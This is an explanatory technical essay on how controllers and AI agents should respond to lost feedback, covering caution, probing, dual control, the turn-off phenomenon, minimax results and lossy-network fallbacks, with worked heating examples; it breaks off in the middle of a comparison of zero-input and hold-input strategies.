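# Should an AI system act less when it stops receiving feedback about its effects?

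## What it means to lose feedback, and what acting less can mean

Feedback is information about the effects of an action that helps to choose the next one. Thermostats, insulin pumps, trading programs and software agents all depend on it, and all sometimes lose it because a sensor breaks, a radio link drops, or the person checking the work goes home. The system must still follow some course in the meantime, which may be to do nothing. People often think it should act more gently until the feedback returns, and this is sometimes right, but "more gently" covers several different instructions, which can conflict even in a machine as simple as a heater.

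A small controller switches a house's boiler on and off, using readings from a thermometer in the hall. One winter night the thermometer fails. Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant, here the house and its boiler. The state is whatever about the plant affects what happens next, here the indoor temperature. The action is the share of each hour for which the boiler runs, and the gain is how strongly that action affects the plant's state. The cost assigns numbers to what the owner wants to avoid: cold rooms, fuel bills and, far worse than either, a burst pipe. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, such as "run the boiler longer the further the hall is below 20 °C". Until it failed, the thermometer supplied an outcome signal, which is any information a system receives about the effects of its actions, whether a measurement, a reward or a confirmation.

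Some invented numbers make the example more useful. Suppose that the boiler, running all the time, can hold the house 40 °C above the outside temperature, and that running half the time holds it 20 °C above. Write *O* for the outside temperature, *T* for the indoor temperature and *u* for the share of time the boiler runs. The house drifts towards *O* + 40*u* and covers a tenth of the remaining distance every hour:

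next hour's temperature = *T* + 0.1 × (*O* + 40*u* − *T*)

When it is 0 °C outside and the owner wants 20 °C inside, the right share is 50%. The 40 in the formula is the gain. A controller with a working thermometer can manage with a poor estimate of the gain, because if the hall is only 18 °C, the controller runs the boiler for longer. Once the thermometer fails, the controller can no longer correct for a wrong gain or a change in the weather, so either one can leave the house too hot or too cold.

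### Measurements received and measurements still to come

A boiler on a timer heats from six to nine every morning, however warm the house is. This is open-loop action, which is chosen without new measurements of its effects. Flayac, Dahia and colleagues (2023), in *Nonlinear Fisher Particle Output Feedback Control*, restate an older classification of policies that starts with this case. An open-loop policy fixes the whole sequence of actions at the start, using the initial information and a model of the system being controlled. A feedback policy chooses each action using all measurements so far, but plans as if no more will come.

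In everyday engineering, "closed-loop" means any control that uses feedback. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, use the term more narrowly. Their closed-loop policy uses past measurements and also accounts for what the instruments could show in the future, how likely each result is, and what the controller would do in response. They call this "preposterior analysis".

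Suppose the heater's thermometer fails at ten in the evening, and a neighbour will bring a spare at seven the next morning. A feedback policy sets the boiler using only the readings up to ten o'clock, while a closed-loop policy also takes the neighbour's visit into account. The level it chooses has to be tolerable for only nine hours, not a week, because the new reading will allow a correction in the morning. The policy might even run the boiler at one steady, slightly higher level all night, because a reading taken after a steady run would give a better estimate of the gain. This is called probing, which means acting partly to learn, even if the immediate result is worse. A controller can calculate both probing and its counterpart, caution, which means changing an action, usually by making it smaller, because its effect is uncertain.

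Under the narrower definition, a loss of feedback can also matter before it happens. A feedback policy responds to a sensor failure only after the sensor fails. But if a closed-loop policy's model includes a fair chance that the thermometer will fail tonight, the policy can warm the house a little beforehand.

Planning for every future measurement usually takes too much computation to be practical, so engineers also build policies that plan for only the next few. These form a middle class in the scheme that Flayac and colleagues describe. How much each refinement improves performance is still a research question. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) studies this question for systems in which the action affects how informative the measurements are. A certainty-equivalent controller acts as if its best estimate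 were the truth.

Much of the more recent work on lost feedback comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns its policy by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. It adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. Reward is roughly cost with the sign reversed. A control engineer usually has a model of the plant, but the agent often lacks one, so it has to explore by trying actions with uncertain results to find out whether any of them beats the best one so far. The standard mathematical setting, the Markov decision process, assumes that a reward arrives after every action. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) notes that this assumption fails in many real applications.

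### Four signals that can go missing

People use "losing feedback" for at least four different events, and a sensible response to one may be a poor response to another.

When the thermometer breaks, the controller loses only its state measurement, *T*. The boiler still responds to commands and the owner still wants 20 °C. The controller can still estimate the temperature from its last reading, a record of its own actions since then and perhaps a model like the formula above. The estimate gets worse with every hour, mostly because the controller has no data on changes in the wind.

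Now suppose that the thermometer works but the commands fail to arrive. This can happen in many heating systems because the thermostat and the boiler switch are separate devices. Honeywell's specification sheet *DT92 Wireless Digital Room Thermostat* (2015) describes a battery-powered thermostat that sends radio messages to a relay box, which turns the boiler on and off. Mesquita and Hespanha model this kind of layout with two unreliable channels, one from the sensor to the controller and the other from the controller to the actuator, the part that carries out commands (here, the relay). If the radio fails, the thermostat can still measure the temperature but can't switch the boiler, so the relay box has to act without a temperature reading. Someone must therefore choose a fallback action in advance, a preset response for the box to carry out on its own. It also matters whether the sender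 can detect the loss. The DT92's radio works in both directions, so the thermostat can detect the loss and flash a warning symbol until contact returns. With a one-way radio, it would keep sending commands without detecting that they weren't received.

An agent can lose its reward signal while all its sensors still work. For example, a heating controller may receive a reading of 20 °C from the hall but no information about whether the people in the house are comfortable or what the gas cost. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes this from the more familiar problem of sparse rewards, where the agent sees every reward but nearly all of them are zero. When a reward is hidden, the agent receives no number at all, even though the good or harm has happened and still counts. Recording the missing reward as zero would be making up a measurement. In some tasks the agent can ask for the missing reward,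 though asking may carry a penalty, and researchers have developed a formal model of such tasks.

The last kind of loss happens when a person stops answering. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a supervisor who scores an agent's work and then leaves. The rewards are then hidden from the agent, but the task is the same, and the supervisor would still give the same scores if present. Most supervisors also approve plans, answer questions, change the goal or call a halt, and the agent loses all of that when they leave. Their silence is also harder to interpret than a dead sensor. An owner who used to turn the dial down every evening, and has not touched it for three days, may be content, ill or away.

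This loss makes an old engineering question pressing for AI agents. In these agents, a language model chooses a step, carries it out through a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and chooses the next step. They now work for hours or days without a person watching, so a rule that halted an agent whenever nobody replied would halt it most of the time. But if the agent took silence for approval, a mistake from the first hour could affect the whole job. A tool may also return nothing, and the agent may then be unable to tell whether the command never arrived or the confirmation was lost.

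### Six ways to act less

An engineer who wants the heater to "act less" after a failure has at least these options:

- Smaller actions. The boiler runs 25% of the time where it ran 50% before.
- Fewer actions. The relay switches less often, which need not mean less heat: twelve minutes of burning once an hour is the same share as two minutes six times an hour.
- Only reversible actions. An overheated room cools down once the boiler stops. A burst pipe does not mend itself.
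- A preset level that somebody chose at installation, with no reference to the weather that night.
- The last action, held until a new command arrives. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, calls this the hold-input strategy and compares it with a zero-input strategy, which sets the action to zero whenever a command fails to arrive.
- Halting. The boiler goes off and stays off until a person restarts it, whereas a zero-input controller resumes with the next command that gets through.

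Honeywell's heating controls combine several of these responses. If the DT92's temperature measurement fails, the unit calls for 10% of full heating. If the radio fails, the relay box either switches the boiler off or runs it 20% of the time, depending on the installer's setting. In a related model, the box enters its fail-safe mode after an hour without a message and returns to normal automatically when messages resume, according to Honeywell Home's *CM900 Wireless Installation Guide* (2006). The factory setting is off, so installers who need frost protection during a radio failure must select 20%. The guide reserves "off" for systems that have a separate frost thermostat or do not need one.

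Frost protection matters because kitchen and bathroom pipes generally have no insulation of their own and depend on the heat of the house, as the U.S. Department of Energy's *Turn Down the Temperature, but Don't Let Your Pipes Freeze!* (2023) explains. The State of Indiana's *Preventing Frozen Pipes* advises people who travel in winter to set the thermostat no lower than 55 °F, about 13 °C, and to have a neighbour check the house regularly, which provides a backup outcome signal.

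The controller in the invented house stops receiving temperatures when it is 20 °C inside and 0 °C outside, with the boiler running half the time. The outside temperature then either stays at 0 °C or, on a cold night, drops at once to −12 °C. For each response, the formula gives the temperature the house drifts towards and how long the indoor air takes to reach freezing on the cold night.

| Response | Boiler runs | House drifts to, 0 °C outside | House drifts to, −12 °C outside | Hours until 0 °C indoors on the cold night |
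|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 0% | 0 °C | −12 °C | about 9 |
| Low preset | 10% | 4 °C | −8 °C | about 12 |
| Higher preset | 20% | 8 °C | −4 °C | about 17 |
| Half the last share | 25% | 10 °C | −2 °C | about 23 |
| Hold the last share | 50% | 20 °C | 8 °C | never |
| Hold the relay in its "on" position | 100% | 40 °C | 28 °C | never |

Switching off is the smallest action in the table, and on the cold night it leads soonest to irreversible damage. An instruction to take only small actions therefore conflicts with an instruction to avoid irreversible outcomes. Keeping this house at Indiana's 13 °C to protect the pipes, with −12 °C outside, would take a share of about 63%, so the boiler would have to burn more fuel than it did before the failure.

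"Hold the last action" is also ambiguous. If it means holding the share, the house gets chilly but the pipes stay intact. If it means holding the relay where it was when the failure occurred, the house overheats or freezes, depending on whether the boiler was burning at that moment.

How long the loss of feedback lasts matters as much as the choice of response. Turning the boiler off for an hour cools this house by about 3 °C, even on the cold night, which is acceptable if it avoids running a boiler with no measurements. Turning it off for a weekend breaks the pipes. The gain, which is how far above the outside temperature the boiler can hold the house, also matters. In a better-insulated house where the same boiler had a gain of 70 °C, the 20% preset would keep the indoor air at 2 °C, just above freezing. The relay box that applies the preset has no information about the gain or how long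 the loss will last.

"Off" can mean something different when the signal is lost. Pressing the off button on a working DT92 thermostat leaves frost protection on by default, so the thermostat keeps measuring the temperature and calls for heat if the room falls to 5 °C. A relay box set to switch off when the radio fails provides no heat at all, because frost protection depends on feedback from the thermostat.

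## A controller that does not know how strongly its actions work

The boiler in the invented house had a gain of exactly 40 °C. A real controller has only an estimate of that number, which it can improve by running the boiler and reading the thermometer. While the boiler stays off, the controller can learn how fast the house loses heat but not how much heat the boiler can supply. So an action changes both the plant's state and how accurately the controller can predict the results of later actions. In *Dual control theory. I* (1960), Feldbaum introduced dual control, which means choosing actions with both effects in mind. The sequel, *Dual control theory. II* (1960), derives the best policy in general form for an open-loop system and a closed-loop one, and compares the two.

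The two effects often call for different actions. In *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a lecture at the Technical University of Denmark, Ritschel (2025) calls this the fundamental paradox of adaptive control, because a controller needs small signals to keep a plant steady but large ones to estimate its properties. Losing feedback changes this trade-off, since the controller learns nothing from an action if it receives no measurement of the effect.

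### The cautious rule

Take a plant that is *x* units away from its target. An action *u* moves it by *bu*, where *b* is the gain, and leaves it *x* + *bu* away. The controller has an estimate of *b* with mean *m* and variance *p*, the average squared error of the estimate. Let the cost be the square of the remaining deviation, so that missing by 2 costs four times as much as missing by 1. Averaged over the possible values of *b* (the E below stands for this average), the cost is

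E[(*x* + *bu*)²] = (*x* + *mu*)² + *pu*²

The first term is what the action would cost if the estimate were exact. The second is the price of the uncertainty. It grows with the square of the action, because the action multiplies any error in the gain. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, that is, where 2*m*(*x* + *mu*) + 2*pu* = 0. Solving for *u* gives the cautious rule:

*u* = −*mx* / (*m*² + *p*)

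A certainty-equivalent controller ignores *p* and applies the full correction, −*x*/*m*. With *x* = 1 and *m* = 1, the two compare as follows.

| Variance of the gain, *p* | Cautious action | Average cost of the cautious action | Average cost of the full correction, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

Doing nothing gives a loss of 1 in every row. The full correction is therefore no better than inaction at a variance of 1, and at a variance of 4 its loss is four times as large. Unless *m* is zero, the cautious action is always better than inaction, though its advantage shrinks as the variance grows. Uncertainty about the gain is thus a reason to do less, but in this one-step problem it is a reason to stop only if the controller's best guess is that the action has no effect. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian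 Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) derives a version with a penalty on the action itself, which is added to *m*² and *p* in the denominator and shrinks the action further.

Economists know the same attenuation from Brainard's *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), which considers governments that are unsure how strongly the economy responds to their actions. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), explains that earlier models mostly included only random shocks that add to the outcome. Such a shock adds a constant to the average cost above, which does not change which *u* is best. On this account, a central bank has reason to move interest rates more cautiously if it cannot predict their effect, but not if it only cannot predict next year's oil price. The Bank of England's *monetary policy and uncertainty* describes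 research by its staff on whether uncertainty about the effect of policy should make policy slower or smoother.

A broken thermometer is more like an uncertain oil price than an uncertain interest-rate effect. If the controller has only an estimate of *x*, and the estimate's error is unrelated to any error in the gain, the variance of *x* also adds only a constant to the expected loss, so the best action is the same as if the estimate were an exact measurement. In this simple problem, losing the state measurement alone is no reason to act less. The conclusion needs more care for unstable plants, where a small error grows if left uncorrected.

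The errors in the estimated gain and deviation soon become linked, however. Suppose the controller starts at *x* = 1 with *m* = 1 and *p* = 0.25, applies −0.8, and then gets no reading. It estimates the remaining deviation as 0.2, so applying the cautious rule again would give −0.16. But if the gain is larger than estimated, the first action has already moved the plant further than estimated, and a second push in the same direction makes the error worse. When the calculation includes this link, the best second action is exactly zero (if nothing else disturbs the plant), because the first action was already the best total for the information available and no information has arrived since. With a working sensor, the controller could correct whatever deviation remained, so a series of cautious actions would still bring the plant close to its target. Ritschel's general form of the cautious rule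 has an extra term for such links.

### Caution and probing over two periods

The cautious rule treats each action as if it were the last. To see what planning ahead adds, Bar-Shalom and Tse studied a problem with two actions and one measurement between them. The plant starts at zero, which is also its target, and follows

next state = 0.7 × state + *bu* + 3.5 + noise

The constant 3.5 pushes the plant away from its target in each period, and the controller uses *u* to push it back. After the first action, the controller measures the state perfectly, but because of the noise, this measurement gives only imprecise evidence about *b*. The controller then chooses the second action. The loss is half the sum of the two squared states and the two squared actions, with a weight *r* on the actions.

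In Case I the estimate of the gain has a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 0.5, the noise has a variance of 0.2, and *r* is 1. There is roughly one chance in four that the real gain is positive, so that a push meant to help does harm. Bar-Shalom and Tse approximate the expected cost of the first action as the sum of three parts:

- The deterministic part is the cost if the estimate were exact. It is lowest at an action of 2.53, which is therefore the certainty-equivalent choice.
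- The caution part covers uncertainty that the action cannot reduce but can make more or less expensive. It rises steeply with the action, since a large input through a poorly known gain leaves the state hard to predict.
- The probing part covers the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes its second choice. It falls as the first action grows, because a larger action gives a better estimate.

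The sum is lowest at 1.33. Caution outweighs probing here because a larger action would raise the caution part by more than it would lower the probing part.

To check the approximation, Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated the whole problem 10,000 times for each first action, drawing a new gain each time, and searched for the action with the lowest average cost. They also tested four other methods. Open-loop-optimal feedback allows for uncertainty about the gain but not for future improvement in the estimate. The two adaptive methods, by MacRae and by Chow, allow somewhat for learning. Case IV differs from Case I in that the gain has a mean of zero and *r* is only 0.2.

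| Method | Case I: first action | Case I: cost | Case IV: first action | Case IV: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 2.53 | 18.158 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Open-loop-optimal feedback | 1.71 | 17.239 | 0 | 24.10 |
| MacRae's adaptive method | 1.74 | 17.246 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Chow's adaptive method | 1.998 | 17.396 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Bar-Shalom and Tse's closed-loop method | 1.33 | 17.350 | 2.40 | 18.70 |
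| Optimum found by simulation | 1.63 | 17.230 | 1.67 | 17.60 |

In Case I, the optimal action is about a third smaller than the certainty-equivalent action, and its cost is 5% lower. Acting less is right here, but never acting would have a cost of 24.08, far higher than that of any method in the table.

In Case IV the action is equally likely to push the plant in either direction. Four of the methods do nothing in the first period, and because this yields no evidence about the gain, they also do nothing in the second. The optimal controller applies an action of 1.67 purely as an experiment, so its sign does not matter. This makes the first state slightly worse on average, but the measurement that follows cuts the variance of the gain from 0.5 to about 0.06. The second action can then push in the right direction, and the total cost falls by 27%. *A continuous time formulation of stochastic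 dual control* (2020) contains a similar case, in which two actions each have an expected effect of zero. A controller that does not plan for learning would neither act nor learn there over the entire period.

A more elaborate method does not always do better in this example. Bar-Shalom and Tse's method is overcautious in Case I and does worse there than open-loop-optimal feedback, which ignores learning. They attribute this partly to the short horizon and partly to what they call accidental learning, meaning that any action taken to control the plant also gives some information about the gain. They call Case IV the only one of their seven cases in which caution does not dominate, but the simulated optimum also exceeds the certainty-equivalent action in Case VII, by 0.85 to 0.34. Case VII puts no penalty on the first state, so an experiment there is penalized only for the effort of the action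 itself. Their method chose 0.08 and had the highest cost of the six methods.

Bar-Shalom (1985) later wrote in *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement* that uncertainty makes the best control less aggressive in some problems and more aggressive in others.

### The same plant without the measurement

Bar-Shalom and Tse did not simulate the loss of the middle measurement, but a few lines of algebra are enough to work out its effect. Keep everything in Case IV the same, and suppose that the sensor fails before the first action and that the controller has detected the failure. It must now choose both actions, *u*₀ and *u*₁, without seeing the result of the first. Writing *v*₀ and *v*₁ for the noise, the two states are

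*x*₁ = *bu*₀ + 3.5 + *v*₀

*x*₂ = *b*(0.7*u*₀ + *u*₁) + 5.95 + 0.7*v*₀ + *v*₁

The gain has a mean of zero and a variance of 0.5, so when the squares are averaged, every term with a single *b* disappears and every *b*² becomes 0.5. That leaves

average cost = 24.08 + 0.25*u*₀² + 0.25(0.7*u*₀ + *u*₁)² + 0.1*u*₀² + 0.1*u*₁²

Every term after 24.08 is a square with a positive weight, so any action raises the cost, and the best plan is to do nothing in both periods. If the controller still applied 1.67 in the first period and then made the best choice in the second, the cost would be about 25.15.

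The same algebra for Case I gives a different answer.

| | First action, with measurement | Cost | First action, without measurement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case I | 1.63 | 17.23 | 1.50 | 19.34 |
| Case IV | 1.67 | 17.60 | 0 | 24.08 |

When the sensor works, the controller should take almost the same first action in Case I and Case IV. When it doesn't, the controller should carry on nearly as before in Case I but stop in Case IV. The action in Case I is useful mainly because it pushes the plant towards its target, which it does whether or not anyone measures the result. In Case IV, the action is useful only for what can be learned by measuring its effect. An engineer choosing a fallback therefore needs to know why the controller was acting, as well as how large its last action was.

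The timing of the missing measurement also matters. A reading at the end of Case IV would be useless, because no decision follows it. In a longer problem, a reading after an outage could still provide evidence about actions taken during the outage, so a probe made while the sensor is out could be worthwhile.

A controller may act to get more accurate sensor readings as well as to learn about the gain. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) considers a linear plant whose sensor noise depends on where the plant is, so moving the plant can make later readings more accurate. The paper also recounts a theorem by Bar-Shalom and Tse, who argued that in problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, acting on the best estimate is optimal exactly when the controller's actions do not affect how accurate the estimate is. Derpich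 and Yüksel later found a flaw in half of the proof. Their counterexample is a system where actions do affect the accuracy but acting on the best estimate is still optimal, which shows that a controller able to improve its estimate does not always benefit from acting to do so.

### How caution can shut a controller down

The cautious rule has a defect that appears only over many periods. When the variance of the gain is high, the rule makes actions small. Their effects are then hard to distinguish from noise, so the estimate of the gain improves very little. If the gain also changes over time, the old evidence goes out of date, the variance rises, and the rule makes the next action even smaller. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon.

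Klenske and Hennig give the formula for how one measured action changes the variance of a constant gain. With an added term *D* for the variance that drift introduces between one action and the next, it reads

new *p* = *pQ* / (*Q* + *u*²*p*) + *D*

where *Q* is the variance of the noise. A large action makes the fraction small. If *u* is zero, the fraction is just *p*, and the variance rises by *D*.

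Suppose that a disturbance puts the plant one unit off target before every action. The estimated gain is 0.2, with an initial variance of 0.2. The noise has a variance of 0.5, and *D* is 0.1. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that the measurements leave the mean estimate at 0.2 throughout. The table compares the cautious rule with a controller that always applies −1. The costs exclude the noise, which is the same for both.

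| Step | Cautious action | Variance under the cautious rule | Average cost | Variance with −1 every time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.83 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 2 | −0.67 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| 3 | −0.57 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| 5 | −0.45 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| 10 | −0.31 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.92 |

At every step, the cautious action has the lowest expected loss given the controller's current estimate. By the tenth step, however, the cautious policy has a higher expected loss than the steady one, because its estimate has become so much worse. In this example, the cautious rule can never remove more than 0.08 of variance in a step, while drift adds 0.1, so the variance keeps rising and the action keeps shrinking towards zero. Under the steady action, the variance levels off at 0.28. The steady controller would also detect a change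 in the gain sooner. If the real gain drifted to 1 or −1, the steady action would have large, obvious effects, while the shrinking cautious action would produce very little evidence.

Ritschel says that turn-off usually happens when the gain or the control signal is small. He concludes that the cautious controller suits plants whose properties are constant or nearly so, but is not generally suited to plants that change over time. Feldbaum had already studied drifting plants in *On optimal control of Markov processes* (1962), where he found that the best controller stores new information about the plant while its obsolete information degrades. A test in Cervin's *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (1998) supports Ritschel's conclusion. The test used a very simple plant, an integrator, whose state stays where it is unless something moves it, with a gain that varied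 over time. An approximate dual controller performed much better than both the cautious and the certainty-equivalent ones.

Turn-off is a serious objection to any blanket rule that a system should act less when it is uncertain, because acting less can make it more uncertain. A controller might settle into near-inaction even with all its sensors working, and its low activity would look like prudence.

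The objection applies, however, only where acting produces information that reaches the controller. When the sensor has failed, the variance rises by *D* at every step whatever the controller does. A larger action then doesn't improve the estimate, and can be justified only by its direct effect on the plant. The argument against timidity is therefore strong for a controller with a poor model and a good sensor, and weak for one with no sensor. For a controller with an intermittent sensor, the argument's strength is somewhere in between, depending on how soon the next reading will come. A probe is also acceptable only if the plant can survive it, which severely restricts probing when the plant is a patient, for example.

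### Why the best policy is so hard to compute

In principle, a dual controller finds the right balance between caution and probing by minimising the total expected cost, without a rule of thumb. Mathematicians write this problem as a Bellman equation, which defines the lowest achievable cost from now on as the cost of this step plus the lowest achievable cost from the next one. Solving it means working backwards from the last decision, where the cautious rule is optimal because no later decision can use what the controller learns.

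Klenske and Hennig work through what they call perhaps the simplest possible example, with a single state, one unknown gain and two actions. The first action determines how informative the measurement is, the measurement determines the new mean and variance, and these determine the second action. The second action is a ratio of polynomials in the unknown gain, so even here the average over possible gains has no closed formula. They could still find the best first action by random sampling. In their example, the average cost has a low point on either side of a first action of zero, so the best controller probes a little in one direction or the other.

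The computation grows quickly with the size of the problem, because the controller has to plan over every state the plant might be in and every estimate it might have by then. With six unknown parameters, the estimate alone consists of six means and 21 variances and covariances. A grid with ten values for each of those 27 numbers would have 10²⁷ points. *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* compares dynamic programming, which uses such a grid, with a method that doesn't. The two gave similar losses in one and two dimensions. In three, the grid had to be so coarse that dynamic programming gave a loss of 43.0, against 35.3 for the other method. Even for the integrator with a constant unknown gain, Åström and Helmersson had to compute the dual control law numerically in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (1986).

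Engineers therefore use approximations, and *Adaptive dual control* (2002) notes that many of them start from the cautious controller and add some probing. The usual ways to do this, according to Ritschel, are to set a minimum size for the action, cap the variance of the gain, add a small test signal, or add a term to the cost function that penalizes poor estimates. He warns that a minimum size does not prevent turn-off, but it disturbs the plant enough to produce some evidence when turn-off happens. Bar-Shalom and Tse's method, which uses the three-part cost function, was practical for modest problems in the 1970s. A run with 20 periods, three state variables and six unknown parameters took about 45 seconds on a Univac 1108.

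*Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) uses a similar approach for a plant whose best operating point is unknown. Its cost function has one term for the distance from the estimated best point and another for the uncertainty of that estimate. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) also encourages exploration. It adds a bonus to the standard method for linear plants with quadratic costs, so that the controller underestimates the cost of actions with uncertain effects. The calculation is almost as simple as it is without the bonus.

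All of these methods require someone to choose a number, such as the size of the test signal or the weight on uncertainty, and that choice usually assumes a working sensor. If the sensor fails and the probing continues, the experiments raise the cost without returning any results, as in Case IV, where the cost rose from 24.08 to 25.15.

Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, also help explain where the value of probing comes from. They study a plant whose output is the action multiplied by a set of unknown gains, plus noise. They prove that the squared mean of the gain estimate plus its variance has the same expected value whatever the action. A good experiment therefore lowers the variance and raises the expected squared mean by the same amount, which gives the controller an estimate it can use. In Case IV the mean starts at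 zero and the variance at 0.5. After an action of 1.67, the variance is about 0.06 and the squared mean averages about 0.44.

From this identity they show that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution of the appropriate kind, that an optimal policy exists, and that standard step-by-step methods converge on it. Earlier proofs of this type required limits on the size of actions and costs. Their proof replaces the usual bell-shaped noise with a simplified kind that has the same mean and variance, and they leave open how close the resulting policy is to the optimum for the original problem. The proof also doesn't show that the methods converge quickly, and it doesn't reduce the size of the grid.

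### Planning for the worst gain

The analysis so far has relied on averages, which need a probability for every possible gain. Minimax control needs no such probabilities, because it chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over all the gains and disturbances the designer allows for. Two recent exact solutions show that worst-case planning does not always favour gentle action.

*On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (Rantzer, 2025) studies a controller that knows the strength of its actions but not their sign, like someone steering a boat without knowing whether the rudder cable is crossed. If the evidence collected so far reaches a threshold that depends on the current deviation, the controller acts as though its best estimate were true. Otherwise it randomises, because any predictable choice has a worst case in which it is wrong. With one state variable,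 it can do this by tossing a coin that is fair at the start and increasingly weighted towards the more likely sign as evidence builds up.

Even when the controller has no evidence about the sign, its random action has the same average square as the full correction, so a lack of knowledge changes the action's direction without making it smaller. The result depends on the generous assumptions that the controller measures the full state after every step and incurs no penalty for acting. Without those measurements, it could learn nothing from the coin tosses.

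A second paper, *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026), penalises actions and allows a wider range of unknown gains, with a single input. Doing nothing can then be part of the best policy, and if the plant settles quickly enough on its own, the controller never needs to act. In a simulation, the plant has one direction in which deviations grow by 10% a step and another in which they halve, and it starts close to the second. For the first three steps the controller does nothing, because exploring is not yet worth the penalty, and so it learns nothing about the gain. It then randomises its action for a single step, learns the gain quickly, and relies on its estimate from there on. A monitor that saw only the first three steps could easily mistake this for turn-off, but here the controller acts once the deviation starts to matter.

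Jia (2026), in *Sharp Critical Minimax Laws and No-Learning Thresholds in Continuous-Time Adaptive Control*, finds the exact point at which experimenting begins to pay. In the simplest version, the unknown gain *h* lies somewhere between −*H* and *H*, and the ideal action would be −*h*. The controller acts for a time *T* and sees the effect of its actions through noise of fixed strength. Zero action, and therefore no learning, is the best worst-case policy exactly when

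*H*⁴*T* ≤ ½

For *T* = 1, that means *H* can be at most about 0.84. Up to that value, any action large enough to reveal the gain does more harm than the knowledge can offset. Above it, some experimenting improves the worst case.

Because of the fourth power, giving the controller sixteen times as long to use what it learns halves the range of gains for which doing nothing is justified. The same scaling holds approximately for a task repeated over many episodes. A controller with a weak and uncertain actuator may do best not to use it on a short job, but should find out what it does if there are years of work ahead.

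Jia shows that just above the boundary, the benefit of the best possible experiment is extremely small, roughly proportional to the fourth power of the distance from the boundary. A designer who is unsure which side a nearby plant falls on therefore loses almost nothing by choosing inaction. The loss from inaction becomes serious well above the boundary, where the gain could be large in either direction and a measurement would soon show which.

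## A controller whose measurements or commands get lost

A controller that is unsure of its gain often has a reason to act less. A different problem arises when the controller has an exact model of the plant, including its gain, but some measurements never reach the controller or some commands never reach the plant. Engineers took up this problem partly because radio is cheaper than cable. In *Foundations of Control and Estimation over Lossy Networks*, Schenato, Sinopoli and colleagues point out that installation accounts for more than half the cost of a building's heating and ventilation system, and that most of that cost is wiring. They add that carmakers were reluctant to rely on a radio link for brakes and steering.

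A plant with one state variable is enough to show most of what happens:

next *x* = *ax* + *u* + noise

As before, *x* is the deviation from the target and *u* is the action, but the gain is now exactly 1. The noise averages zero and has variance *Q*. If nothing corrects a deviation, it is multiplied by *a* at each step. In the invented house *a* is 0.9, because a tenth of the gap closes every hour. Such a plant is stable, meaning it settles by itself. A broom balanced on a palm has an *a* above 1, so a small tilt becomes a large one. The cost is the sum of the squared deviations, sometimes with a penalty on the squared actions.

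### When the measurements stop

While readings are missing, the controller acts on its model's prediction of the state. If every command gets through, the best action according to Schenato and colleagues' equations is still the usual multiple of the estimated deviation, however many readings have gone missing.

If *a* = 1.2, actions carry no penalty, and the predicted deviation is 10, the usual action is −12, which brings the expected deviation to zero. A controller that halved its action out of caution would leave an expected deviation of 6, adding 36 to the expected squared deviation. The error in the prediction adds the same amount in both cases, as in the one-step problem of the last section.

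After the −12, the controller does nothing until a reading arrives, because its model predicts a deviation of zero. An observer might mistake this for caution. In the house, where *u* is the departure from the usual 50%, the same rule would keep the boiler running half the time.

The prediction still gets worse. If *P* is the variance of its error, then without a reading

*P*(*k* + 1) = *a*²*P*(*k*) + *Q*

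At each step, the plant multiplies the square of the old error by *a*², and fresh noise adds to the error. If the controller starts from a perfect reading and *Q* = 1, the variance grows as follows.

| Steps without a reading | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.9 | *a* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.81 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 3.4 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 4.6 | 85 |
| 20 | 1.33 | 5.2 | 3,338 |

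With *a* = 0.5, a controller that has gone twenty steps without a measurement predicts as well as one that has gone five. With *a* = 1.2, its typical prediction error is about 9 after ten steps and 58 after twenty. No choice of action changes these numbers, because an action moves the plant and the prediction by the same amount. Acting more gently therefore doesn't slow the growth of the error in an unstable plant, and only a new measurement reduces it.

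### Setting the input to zero or holding it

When a command is lost, an actuator that cannot compute anything can either apply zero or hold the last command. Schenato compares these two strategies and notes that holding seems intuitively better, since the right command now is probably close to the last one. Other researchers had mostly assumed zero because it made the equations simpler.

In Schenato's model, each command fails independently with probability *λ*. The controller measures the state exactly and sends a fixed multiple of it as the command. For each fallback, Schenato finds the multiple that minimizes the sum, over all future steps, of the squared deviation plus *r* times the square of the input the plant actually receives. He does this before comparing the fallbacks, so neither has to use a rule designed for the other.

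With no penalty on inputs, no noise and a starting deviation of 1, the costs are

zero: 1 / (1 − *λa*²)

hold: (1 − *λ*²*a*²) / (1 − *λa*²)²

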